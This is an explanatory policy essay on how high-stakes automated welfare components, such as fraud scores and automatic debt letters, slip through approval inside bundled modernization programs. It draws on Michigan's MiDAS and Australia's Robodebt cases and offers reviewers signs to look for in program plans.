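# How high-risk AI escapes review inside modernization programs, and how to separate it out

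## What modernization programs contain and how they are approved

A modernization program is a funded set of changes to an organization's systems and processes that the organization approves and manages together. Governments and companies use these programs for purposes such as retiring old computers, putting paper forms online, saving money and connecting services that grew up separately. Each separable part of a program is a component, and most components are routine. Some programs also include high-stakes components, whose output can change a person's money, liberty, health care, job, home or legal status. Examples include software that affects whether a person receives a benefit, owes a debt, keeps a job or comes under investigation. Bundling means seeking approval or funding for a high-stakes component together with routine ones.

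Suppose a benefits agency wants to replace its ageing systems at a cost of 100 million. The agency and its figures are invented, but the program's eight components are ordinary.

| Component | What it does | How it works | Cost (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud migration | Moves databases from the agency's machines to rented ones | No decision logic | 48 |
| Online portal | Takes applications and shows people their payments | Fixed rules that check forms | 24 |
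| Document scanning | Turns posted payslips and letters into searchable text | Learned text recognition | 12 |
| Staff scheduling | Sets rosters for offices and call centers | Fixed rules | 6 |
| Chatbot | Answers claimants' questions | Generative model | 4 |
| Address matching | Compares claimants' addresses with the population register | Data matching | 3 |
| Fraud score | Ranks claims for investigation | Learned risk score | 2 |
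| Automatic debt letters | Compares reported income with tax records and demands repayment | Data matching plus a fixed rule | 1 |

The fraud score and the debt letters together make up 3 percent of the budget. They are the components that can most clearly cost a claimant money, though address matching can too if a mismatch stops a payment.

### From the idea to the changes after launch

An idea becomes a proposal when someone senior takes charge of it. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026), which officials in the UK and Welsh governments must follow for significant spending, calls this person the senior responsible owner and makes them accountable for developing the proposal and then delivering it. The first paper is a scoping document that sets out the mandate, the broad aims and an early view of feasibility. In the invented agency's scoping document, a single line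 about making better use of data might cover both the fraud score and the debt letters.

The next step is the business case, the document decision makers use to judge a spending proposal. It has to explain why the change is needed, which option gives the best value, how to buy it, whether the organization can afford it and how to deliver it. Officials also quantify the benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework* (2026) covers, for example, productivity gains from AI and "channel shift", the move from phone calls and paper to online service. Approval may come from a minister, the accounting officer (the official who answers to legislators for the spending) or an investment committee of senior officials.

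A program business case covers all the projects in the program together. HM Treasury says each project generally still needs its own business case, so on paper, approving the program does not approve everything in it. The project's case is usually written in three stages: strategic outline, outline and full. A gateway review is scheduled before each approval to check whether a large project is ready for its next stage. But a project is a unit of management and can hold several components. If the agency puts address matching, the fraud score and the debt letters into one project called "payment accuracy", the committee reads one case for all three.

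A simple project can also merge its first two stages if the program has already made the case for change, although HM Treasury tells officials to consider whether giving up that chance for scrutiny is proportionate.

Larger proposals also go to the Treasury. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process* (2026) applies to proposals whose whole-life cost reaches the department's limit, and to those that are novel or contentious, need primary legislation or meet one of a few other conditions. The default is a desk review by the Treasury team that oversees the department's spending. Once the Treasury has approved a program, it may let the department approve the projects within it, provided they are not novel, contentious or likely to have repercussions elsewhere in the public sector. Automatic debt letters could well count as contentious, but someone has to identify them as such first.

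The Treasury's most senior panels receive the feasibility study, the business case, the assurance plan, the accounting officer's assessment, an independent review, plans for evaluation and for realizing benefits, and an early assessment of fraud risk. The list does not include a separate impact assessment, which is a documented study, done before a system is used, of what it may do to the people it affects. Officials do consider effects on people in the business case, because the public sector equality duty requires them to consider whether people with protected characteristics, such as a disability, would fare differently under each option. This is a real check, but it could miss errors in debt letters if they were equally common for every group.

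Central scrutiny of individual purchases has become lighter in the UK. Until April 2026, public bodies needed line-by-line central approval for digital and technology spending above set thresholds. According to the UK government's *Digital Assurance Playbook*, they now share a pipeline of upcoming spending and carry out their own assurance.

A modernization program comes before politicians when it seeks funding in the budget. In Australia, ministers bring policy proposals into the annual Budget, and the Department of Finance advises the finance minister and the Expenditure Review Committee of Cabinet, according to the department's *The Budget Process*. The first principle in its *Budget Process Operational Rules* (2022) is fiscal responsibility, meaning that a proposal should support the government's fiscal strategy. Digital investments are also subject to the Digital Transformation Agency's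 *Digital and ICT Investment Oversight Framework*, from early planning until the planned benefits are realized. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by data matching, won approval as part of a budget package.

Expected savings can reverse the order of importance. Suppose the invented agency expects the debt letters to recover 60 million. The cheapest component would then pay for more than half of the program, and taking it out for separate study would leave a gap in the budget.

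The agency then turns to procurement. It sets the buying strategy in the outline business case, then reports the offers and the contracts it means to sign in the full business case. Under the UK rules, it can sign only after final approval. The supplier and the agency's own staff then build the system. As they build it, they make decisions that no committee has read about, such as how large a mismatch counts as a debt, how many days a person has to reply, and what score sends a claim to an investigator. The project's managers usually see progress against time and cost.

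An approving authority can ask for a pilot at the strategic outline stage to test key assumptions. A pilot may also come just before launch, as a trial on a small group. Either way, the result depends on what the team measures. If the team counts only letters sent and money recovered, the pilot will look like a success even if half the debts are wrong.

Before launch, a further gateway review examines whether the organization is ready for service, and later reviews check whether the expected benefits are being achieved. For the largest UK projects, though, the national body that arranges independent reviews normally reserves these later gates for the highest priorities. After launch, departments must review a program business case at least once a year. A "reset", which HM Treasury defines as a substantial change to objectives, approach, outputs, schedule or whole-life cost, may have to go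 back to the Treasury. Lowering the fraud score's threshold so that it flags twice as many people would rarely appear to meet that definition, so an operations manager could approve it on an ordinary change request.

### Rules, matches, scores and generative models

The table's third column mixes several kinds of automation. A fixed rule is an if/then instruction that a person wrote, such as "if income exceeds the limit, stop the payment." Data matching compares records from two sources to find people whose entries differ. A learned risk score comes from a model that developers fit to past cases, and it estimates how closely a new case resembles earlier ones, such as cases of fraud. A generative model produces text or other material in response to a request. An agent is a generative model that can also use tools, for example to open a file or send a letter.

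An automated decision takes effect without an official or employee judging the case, whereas a decision-support tool scores, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits was formally a decision-support tool, but it still became part of a national scandal.

Two Dutch systems suggest that software with no learning in it needs scrutiny too, not only learned and generative models. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how student grants and speeding fines passed from officials to computers. By the early 1980s, grants officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Speeding cases once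 went through a police officer, a prosecutor and, if necessary, a judge. A new administrative system took them over in 1990, and today a camera supplies the license plate and a central agency sends a fixed fine. Prosecutors used to be able to reduce a fine when a driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this, and at first the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

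Officials also made arbitrary decisions before automation. Bovens and Zouridis describe officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who refused students he saw arriving by car. They also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems, programs that apply written rules, fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too much. Public rules that treat like cases alike have real advantages over arbitrary decisions by officials.

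A rule has no check on its own mistakes. Suppose the invented agency sends 200,000 debt letters and 5 percent, or 10,000, are wrong. The default outcome, meaning what the system does to a person who does not respond, is that the debt stands. If 40 percent of the wrongly accused never reply, 4,000 people end up with debts they do not owe. The fraud score is more sophisticated software, but if it sends 2,000 claims to investigators, it can lead to at most 2,000 wrong debts, even if every flag is mistaken and every investigator is careless.

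Learned models have their own problems, such as reasoning that is hard to interpret and patterns copied from biased records. Generative models can state falsehoods fluently. The kind of automation therefore matters a good deal for how to test a component, but it is a poor guide to whether the component needs review.

### Good reasons for putting components together

Agencies can have sound reasons for bundling. In its next reorganization, around 1996, the Dutch student grants agency set out to build one system for all its tasks, with income data from the tax authority and personal data from the municipalities. It had been running different schemes on different computer systems, and the same people sometimes appeared in several at once. The invented agency has a similar reason to bundle, because stand-alone debt software would need its own copy of the income records, which could go out of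 date or leak.

Contracts are another reason to combine components in one program. If one supplier provides both the portal and the payment records, it cannot blame another supplier when the two don't match. Combining components also helps with the transition, because they depend on each other. The letters need the matched addresses, and the matched addresses need the migrated database, so program managers plan a "critical path", the sequence that finishes the whole program soonest. With a single program, staff retrain once and claimants face one changeover. It also reduces paperwork, since writing eight full business cases for eight components would waste a lot of people's time.

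These are all reasons to build and buy the parts together, but the parts don't all have to be approved with a single signature. The agency could design the database to hold income records without yet deciding whether to send any letters. It would then need a contract clause that lets it drop the letters and a budget that works without the 60 million.

### Two early statements of the problem

Bovens and Zouridis called the endpoint of the Dutch changes a system-level bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge individual cases, and in a screen-level bureaucracy they do so through a computer that does most of the processing. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and the discretion caseworkers once had passes to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn the law into software. Those people make policy when they define a vague term. The student grants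 software, for example, embodied a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court did not accept.

Their remark about approval is most relevant to bundling. Politicians had agreed to the new regulations and the IT investments, but "an explicit debate on the desirability of these transformations never did ensue". They proposed an "informatization review" of new rules to show parliament in advance what policy choices the software would involve. Their evidence is two cases from one country, both in agencies that process huge numbers of routine decisions under detailed law, and they could not show that a debate would have changed the outcome. Their description of how such a change can pass through a series of ordinary approvals is still accurate.

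Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, drew on some 60 submissions from 22 governments and from organizations and individuals in 34 countries for *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019). He argued that "digital transformation" is a neutral-sounding label for changes that are often political, and that governments can present digitization as benign while it comes with budget cuts and harsher sanctions. Where officials made cost-benefit analyses, these covered only finances and left out dignity, autonomy and privacy. Some systems began without a legal basis, so legislators also had no occasion to debate them. He also learned of cases in which ministers decided to go digital without consultation, or departmental officials did so without significant policy discussion, because they regarded the move as an administrative matter.

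That last point nearly defines the problem, but Alston gives no names or numbers for it, so it establishes that the problem occurs but gives little indication of how often. His examples of harm are more specific. In Ontario, the auditor-general reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars, after the province automated eligibility decisions with an adapted IBM package. Sweden's employment service had to reverse a system in which as many as 15 percent of decisions were probably incorrect. More recent work looks beyond errors. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarizes a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of the system Peru uses to decide which households are poor enough for support. They conclude that such systems can reshape whom a government regards as deserving.

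### The reviewer's task

A reviewer of a program like the invented agency's starts by reading the plans component by component, looking for outputs that reach a person, whatever the project is called. Past failures help because they show what a harmful component looked like in the plans before anyone knew it was harmful. The reviewer then needs to know where the ordinary gateway reviews would let such a component through.

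The remedy begins with a review trigger, a written condition that requires any component meeting it to be reviewed separately. Under self-classification, the owner of a system decides whether the trigger applies to it. The owner is usually the person with the most to lose from a delay, so somebody else has to be able to check that decision. A component that meets the trigger needs its own tests and its own approval, from a person who can refuse it without stopping the cloud migration. Companies that buy software in suites need a version of the procedure for features added by vendor updates. Some components will already be running when the review starts, and the reviewer has to find those too.

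## Finding the high-stakes components in a program's plans

The search starts with a list of every decision about a person that the program will change. It lists decisions rather than pieces of software because one piece of software can make several decisions, and one decision can depend on several pieces of software. In the invented benefits agency's program, the cloud migration adds nothing to the list. The debt letters add four decisions: whether a gap between two income records is a debt, how big the debt is, whether to add a penalty, and how to collect the money. Document scanning also belongs on the list, though it looks harmless, if a misread payslip can end up in the income record, because that record is an input to the first decision.

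For each decision, the reviewer notes who makes it now, who or what will make it afterwards, which records it draws on, what happens to a person who doesn't reply, and how a person can get a wrong decision undone. Gaps are useful too, because if nobody on the project knows what happens to people who don't reply, a programmer will probably decide it.

### Reading the documents

Reviewers usually start with the business case, but it is often the least revealing document because it describes aims, and a system that judges people can have much the same aims as one that doesn't. For example, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025) lists streamlined processes, better security, a more intuitive interface and robust anti-fraud protections. The first three are mostly about the computer, but anti-fraud protections are about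 people, so a reviewer would want to know what the system does to someone it suspects.

In the savings table, the reviewer should check where the money in each line comes from. Lower server costs reduce the agency's own spending. Recovered debts and penalties come from individuals, so any such figure must depend on an estimate of how many people the agency will pursue, and the reviewer should ask for that estimate. If another line assumes fewer caseworkers, the reviewer should also ask who will judge the extra cases.

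Process maps show the work as boxes and arrows, usually in a current and a future version. Comparing the two shows which human steps disappear, and the arrow leaving the "no reply" box shows what happens by default. The requirements list in detail what the software must do. Functions described with "store" or "display" are usually safe, while "determine", "terminate" and "recover" suggest components that belong on the high-stakes list. Contract schedules set out what the supplier must deliver, often in plainer terms than the business case.

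Letter templates are short, and a reviewer can read each one as its recipient would, looking for what the recipient is accused of, on what evidence, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they do nothing.

Five signs in these papers call for a closer look:

- The program removes a step at which a person used to judge the case.
- The savings depend on refusing claims or recovering money.
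- The person has to disprove something that the agency used to have to prove.
- The default outcome goes against the person.
- The program puts old data to a new use, such as judging weekly eligibility from a quarterly total.

None of these proves that a component is harmful. A program that drops a human step to approve claims faster mostly helps people. Combinations are more worrying, above all an adverse default outcome in a process where nobody looks at the case first.

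### What Michigan set out to buy

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who lose their jobs and collects the employer taxes that fund them. After the 2008 financial crisis, it faced an unemployment rate that peaked at 15.3 percent and a $3.8 billion debt to the federal government in 2010 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Around the same time, state auditors found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

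The agency was also running on a 30-year-old mainframe, which it replaced with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS cost $47 million and went live in October 2013. Its goals, as summarized in Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), would not have alarmed anyone. They included better customer service, more accurate data, stronger security and privacy, and lower operating costs.

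The contract was more informative. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed it on August 29, 2011, agreeing to adapt an off-the-shelf product for the agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, the work included fraud investigation, overpayments, collections and tax intercepts, which deduct debts from tax refunds. Anyone who read the contract's scope could have put those four items on a decision list two years before launch.

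The agency had also hired a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, to run the project office and advise on fraud. CSG recommended that the agency "[r]everse the current Agency culture", in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. It suggested removing the answers on the fraud questionnaire that led to a finding of no fraud. It also proposed averaging a claimant's earnings when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

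Some of CSG's advice would have protected people. CSG wanted the questionnaire to state clearly that the inquiry was about fraud and what the penalties could be. It also wanted the software only to recommend a decision, which an examiner would then review. But the examiner could have overruled the software only with a manager's approval. The agency wrote the decision rules itself, gave them to FAST to program, and configured the system so that it could also decide cases without an examiner.

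The agency's managers knew they were automating fraud decisions and wanted to, which complicates the idea that a fraud system slipped through inside a harmless upgrade. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of an appeals court ruling, describes an agency that wanted software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible.

Including the fraud work in a modernization project probably affected who checked it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* calls MiDAS a "large, comprehensive modernization project". The agency's benefits team drafted the fraud forms, which went to the legal department, then the head of policy, then the agency's director. The head of policy, Stephen Geskey, whose group was part of the modernization team, testified that he had not personally reviewed whether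 certain forms were legally sufficient. The manager whose team drafted them could not recall anyone discussing due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a fair hearing. Geskey also testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", though the court could not establish which director had received it. A separate review might have given his objection more weight, or the director might have overruled the review too.

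### How MiDAS found fraud

Under Michigan law, an overpayment was fraud only if the claimant had caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS went from a mismatch in the records to a finding of fraud.

MiDAS began with data matching, which compared the wages an employer had reported for a person in a quarter with the weeks in which that person had claimed benefits. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks, a method known as income spreading.

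Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses his job, and truthfully claims benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter. His quarterly total is $5,200. Averaging that over 13 weeks correctly gives $400 a week, but he didn't earn that amount in any week, and the average makes him appear to have worked in every week he claimed.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally provided false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers, three of which led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied intent in the first question. One of the three was "I needed the money", which is presumably true of almost everyone who claims unemployment benefits.

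Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. If a claimant did not reply in time, the default was a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency. The new questionnaire did not include a warning about this, although CSG had wanted claimants to understand that replying was not voluntary. It also left out the facts behind the suspicion, which earlier questionnaires had included.

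The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that this software was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software followed "logic trees", chains of if/then rules, and usually made its fraud findings at night. It could not determine what a claimant had intended, which the law required the agency to establish.

Staff handled some cases. They could open an investigation, enter a mailed reply or make the finding themselves, but they used the same logic trees. When MiDAS moved a case from one stage to the next, the file showed the word "batch" where an employee's name would otherwise be. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, a claimant, but her file listed "batch" as having issued and closed the decisions within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

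### The notices and the penalties

Many people did not know that the agency had accused them. For those who had chosen electronic correspondence, MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent an email telling them to check it, without mentioning fraud or eligibility. Everyone else got a letter at their last known address, even if the post office had already returned mail from there. MiDAS also reviewed six years of claims, so it contacted people who had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to check the account.

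The agency answered that claimants had to keep their details current, and the files give this some support. Someone opened the account of Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the lawsuit is named, 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread. But it is easy to ignore a message that doesn't mention an accusation.

After a default finding, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, often under different case numbers. One explained the overpayment, and the other accused the person of intentional deception without giving a reason to think it was intentional. A third document demanded repayment plus a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, with interest of 1 percent a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then moved to intercept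 tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished the person's wages.

Khadija Cole's case shows how a formula could turn a few months of benefits into a debt of $23,530. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She later cited the identical amounts as evidence of income spreading. The agency demanded that she repay $362 for each week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Cole said that she had never received the questionnaires, although someone had often logged in to her account. She later admitted fraud in a settlement of the debt during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that the finding was wrong.

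### How many findings were wrong

Signs of trouble appeared in the appeals. Michigan Public (2015) reported on a man who hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and won because there was no evidence against him. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General examined the wider pattern in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), released that February. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the auditors' findings that judges had upheld the agency in only 8 percent of misrepresentation cases and that the appeals backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. People who appeal are not a random sample, but the agency's 8 percent success rate is hard to explain by selection alone.

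A second audit, in April 2016, covered the agency's services to claimants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the auditors found that the agency needed to gather and consider more supporting information before concluding that someone had lied, and to give claimants the facts and its reasoning. The auditors put this finding in their most serious category.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, then re-examined old cases with the US Department of Labor. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The reviewers examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had decided the reviewed cases alone, so 93 percent is not the error rate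 for all MiDAS cases.

That left about 31,000 cases. The agency said it still had roughly 28,000 to review, all of which the computer had identified and staff had handled to some extent. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May of that year, reviewers had completed 14,454 cases and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had originally relied on averaged quarterly wages. Carr puts the total wrongly accused at about 40,000 people.

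The error rate was about half as high where staff had been involved, but still far too high for accusations of fraud. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, and it is uncertain which cases belong in which group. The agency later estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its fraud findings from the period had potentially come from automatic decisions. That would be about 10,000 of the 67,740 people on the state's list, fewer than half of the 22,427 cases reported as decided by computer alone. The agency evidently counted "human involvement" in more than one way, so a reviewer should ask what a person has to do to be counted as involved.

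A reversed finding also does not show that the claimant was owed every payment. In the reviews that followed one court settlement, examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested only on a failure to reply, whatever the claimant had done. Some of those people may have been overpaid, and a few may have lied, but the agency had punished them without establishing either.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

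In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that the agency had broken federal law, partly by finding willful deception without having staff assess credibility and intent. Two months earlier, the agency's director had argued that the regulations did not rule out automatic decisions. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Claimants sued in both state and federal court. The first federal case ended in February 2017, when the agency agreed to review its old findings. In the second, Cahoo and four others sued officials and the two contractors. The judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS's built-in procedures failed basic due process standards, but he refused to let the case proceed as a class action because some people got confusing notices, others got none, and the amount of human input varied.

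The state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and twice reached the Michigan Supreme Court. State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that in 2019 the justices limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 they ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024.

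About 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to Carr, an average of less than $7,000 each. The state had already refunded money it had wrongly collected, and the settlement was for the damage that followed. Some people had lost their homes to foreclosure, had their cars repossessed or gone bankrupt. The cutoff date excluded most of those wrongly accused, including people from whom the state first took money in 2014, when MiDAS was in full operation.

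### The replacement

In November 2022, Michigan chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, for more than $78 million over ten years. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) said the new system would include fraud detection and was planned to launch in 2025. NFIB's *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026) reported that technical problems had delayed the employer tax functions until early 2026. The full system, called MiUI, went live on November 9, 2026.

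*Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) describes a plan to automate standard procedures so that staff can concentrate on complex claims. This division of labor is reasonable if suspected fraud counts as complex. The pressure to pursue fraud continues. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a more recent audit of the state office that investigates unemployment insurance fraud found that the agency had calculated fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time and may have missed $840 million. The auditors also said that the agency had not programmed MiDAS correctly.

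Even the move between systems added decisions to the list. Claimants must regularly certify that they still qualify, and MiUI changed the interval from two weeks to one. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reported that some workers might therefore receive notices about late certification, and that others might get them because the old system had been offline. The agency promised to review each case individually and expected to excuse most of them. It also urged workers to answer any questionnaire promptly, so the reviewer's question from MiDAS about what happens to someone who doesn't answer still applies. MiUI also ended certification by phone, which could stop payments to people who struggle to get online.

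### What was visible, and when

| Sign or problem in MiDAS | Where it appeared | When |
|---|---|---|
| Money expected from recoveries | Contract covering overpayments, collections and tax intercepts | 2011 |
| Human step removed | Consultant's advice about reluctant staff; settings that allowed automatic fraud decisions | During design |
| Old data put to a new use | Averaging of quarterly wages; reopening of six years of claims | During design |
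| Proof shifted to the person | Questionnaire that gave no facts to answer | During design |
| Adverse default outcome | Logic tree that turned silence into fraud | During design |
| Trouble with converted records | Consultant's report that old cases made up 33 percent of the workload | September 2014 |
| Accusations that failed on appeal | Judges' decisions and the growing backlog | After launch |
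| Actual error rate | Re-examination of old cases | 2016 and 2017 |

A reviewer who read only the 2011 contract would have known that MiDAS would pursue people for money, but not that it would treat people who didn't respond as guilty. That rule was in the logic trees, which is a reason to read the documents again once the design is finished. No one could have found the 93 percent figure in a plan, although error testing before launch might have given an early estimate. The undelivered letters were easier to foresee, because a system that reopens six years of claims will use addresses up to six years old.

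## How Robodebt was approved inside a budget package

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much the same arithmetic as Michigan's income spreading, but over a whole tax year. The government compared what employers had told the tax office with what people on welfare had declared, spread the employers' figure evenly over the period, and billed people for the difference. Complaints, tribunals and the Commonwealth Ombudsman all failed to stop the scheme, which lasted until November 2019. The government later cancelled the debts and settled a class action. While Michigan's managers had put their fraud work into a contract that anyone could check, Australian officials described the averaging openly in early drafts of their plan, then removed the description before ministers approved it.

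Two inquiries reconstructed how that happened. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, covers the whole scheme. Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the federal public sector. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the drafts and emails almost hour by hour, but its purpose was narrower: to decide whether any of the six had acted corruptly.

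The Department of Human Services paid benefits and pursued overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it.

### From case reviews to automatic averaging

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on their actual earnings each fortnight, so that support arrives when they have little other income. Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply more detail. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

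Robodebt changed this in five ways. Human Services would treat the tax figure as its main evidence of income, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The recipient would have to disprove the figure or take on a debt, possibly with a 10 percent penalty. If the recipient offered no better evidence, the system would average the income automatically. The process would run online with as little staff involvement as possible and reach back about five years. The design had all five warning signs that a reviewer would look for in a program's plans.

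A simplified example shows how Robodebt could produce a false debt. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports paying her $13,000 but gives the whole year as her period of employment. Suppose the first $100 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

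| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the year's income | $13,000 ÷ 26 | $500 a fortnight |
| Subtract the free amount | $500 − $100 | $400 |
| Reduce the benefit by half of that | $400 × 0.5 | $200 a fortnight |
| Repeat for each fortnight on benefit | $200 × 13 | $2,600 |
| Add the 10 percent penalty | $2,600 × 1.1 | $2,860 |

She owes nothing because she earned nothing in any fortnight when she received a benefit. If her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the system would have spread the $13,000 over those fortnights and found no debt, but employers only had to give the financial year. Averaging also works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher whose work features in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, argues that many people on benefits have incomes that vary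 during the year.

The woman could clear herself with payslips if she still had them. Human Services might ask for them five years later, although its website told people to keep payslips for six months.

### A backlog becomes an efficiency project

The idea began early in 2014 with Jason Ryman, a director in Human Services' compliance branch, who discussed with his team how to modernize its work. By March the branch had a paper on "process simplification" and "reduced verification". Staff would send people the tax data and tell them to phone if they wanted to discuss it. If they did nothing, the department would apply the data to their record. Ryman wrote in April that one year's tax file alone contained tens of thousands of high-risk cases, and he asked colleagues for other data sources with a "big bang application". He also saw that they would have to make assumptions about "smoothing"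 income, officials' usual word for averaging.

In a June minute, Ryman claimed that the Act already allowed averaging and that the only obstacle was departmental policy, which made averaging a last resort. He planned to influence that policy "through the de-regulation agenda", the government's drive to reduce paperwork. Asking employers for pay records was paperwork, so dropping the requests counted as deregulation, even though those requests had protected people from wrong debts.

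A Human Services lawyer raised concerns in July about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman thought this would "defeat the purpose". The existing rights to review and appeal later reassured staff, but these could correct a wrong debt only if the person knew about it and objected.

The idea became a possible budget measure in October, when the two departments met to discuss mismatches that nobody had time to examine. Human Services counted 866,857 of them over three tax years. The old reviews, at 20,000 a year, would have taken about 43 years to get through them. The department later planned to finish in four years, or roughly 217,000 a year. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity, expected savings of close to $1 billion.

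The Royal Commission found the reasoning behind such estimates weak. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed roughly the 20,000 most suspicious files from each of those years. Those files probably accounted for most of the recoverable money.

On November 27 a project officer circulated the results of an internal test on data from 2010–11. Averaging produced an overpayment in 94 percent of cases and no debt in the other 6 percent. A high figure was to be expected if the cases came from the pool of mismatches, as seems likely, but a method that finds a debt in almost every case does little to separate people who owe money from people who don't. The test didn't show how many of the debts were real, and the way to find out was to investigate a sample by the old method. An internal memo in December gave more direct evidence of the problem, recording that smoothing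 increased debts by 13.06 percent.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch who received the test results, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. The team nevertheless had a first draft of the budget proposal by mid-December. In a checklist on the last page, staff answered "yes" to whether someone had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the proposal needed legislation. NACC found no evidence that they had consulted a departmental lawyer about either answer.

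### The objections at Social Services

Policy staff at Social Services had already advised on November 7 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, that the resulting debts could be wrong, and that they couldn't see how anyone would defend such decisions in a tribunal or court. They also noticed that the plan might discourage people from appealing. On December 18 an in-house lawyer added that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

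Almost none of this reached Human Services in time. One Social Services official told NACC that she had found the proposal laughable, and another that it had made him want to swear, but neither told Human Services. A branch manager, Murray Kimber, wrote to colleagues in November that they were taking the idea "off the table" and would tell Human Services once the final legal advice arrived. The advice arrived as the Christmas shutdown was starting, and nobody passed it on.

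### The minister asks for options

Scott Morrison became minister for social services on December 23, 2014, and in January he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". A week after his appointment, Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, briefed him on her department. He asked for a paper on how it protected the welfare system and what more it could do, especially about fraud. Withnell included the compliance branch's work as one of the options.

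The January drafts were fairly open about the "income smoothing methodology", stating that it would need a change of policy and possibly of the law. They also stated that the savings, by then $1.2 billion, would more than cover the cost of all the other proposals. Removing this proposal would have left the rest of the package without its funding.

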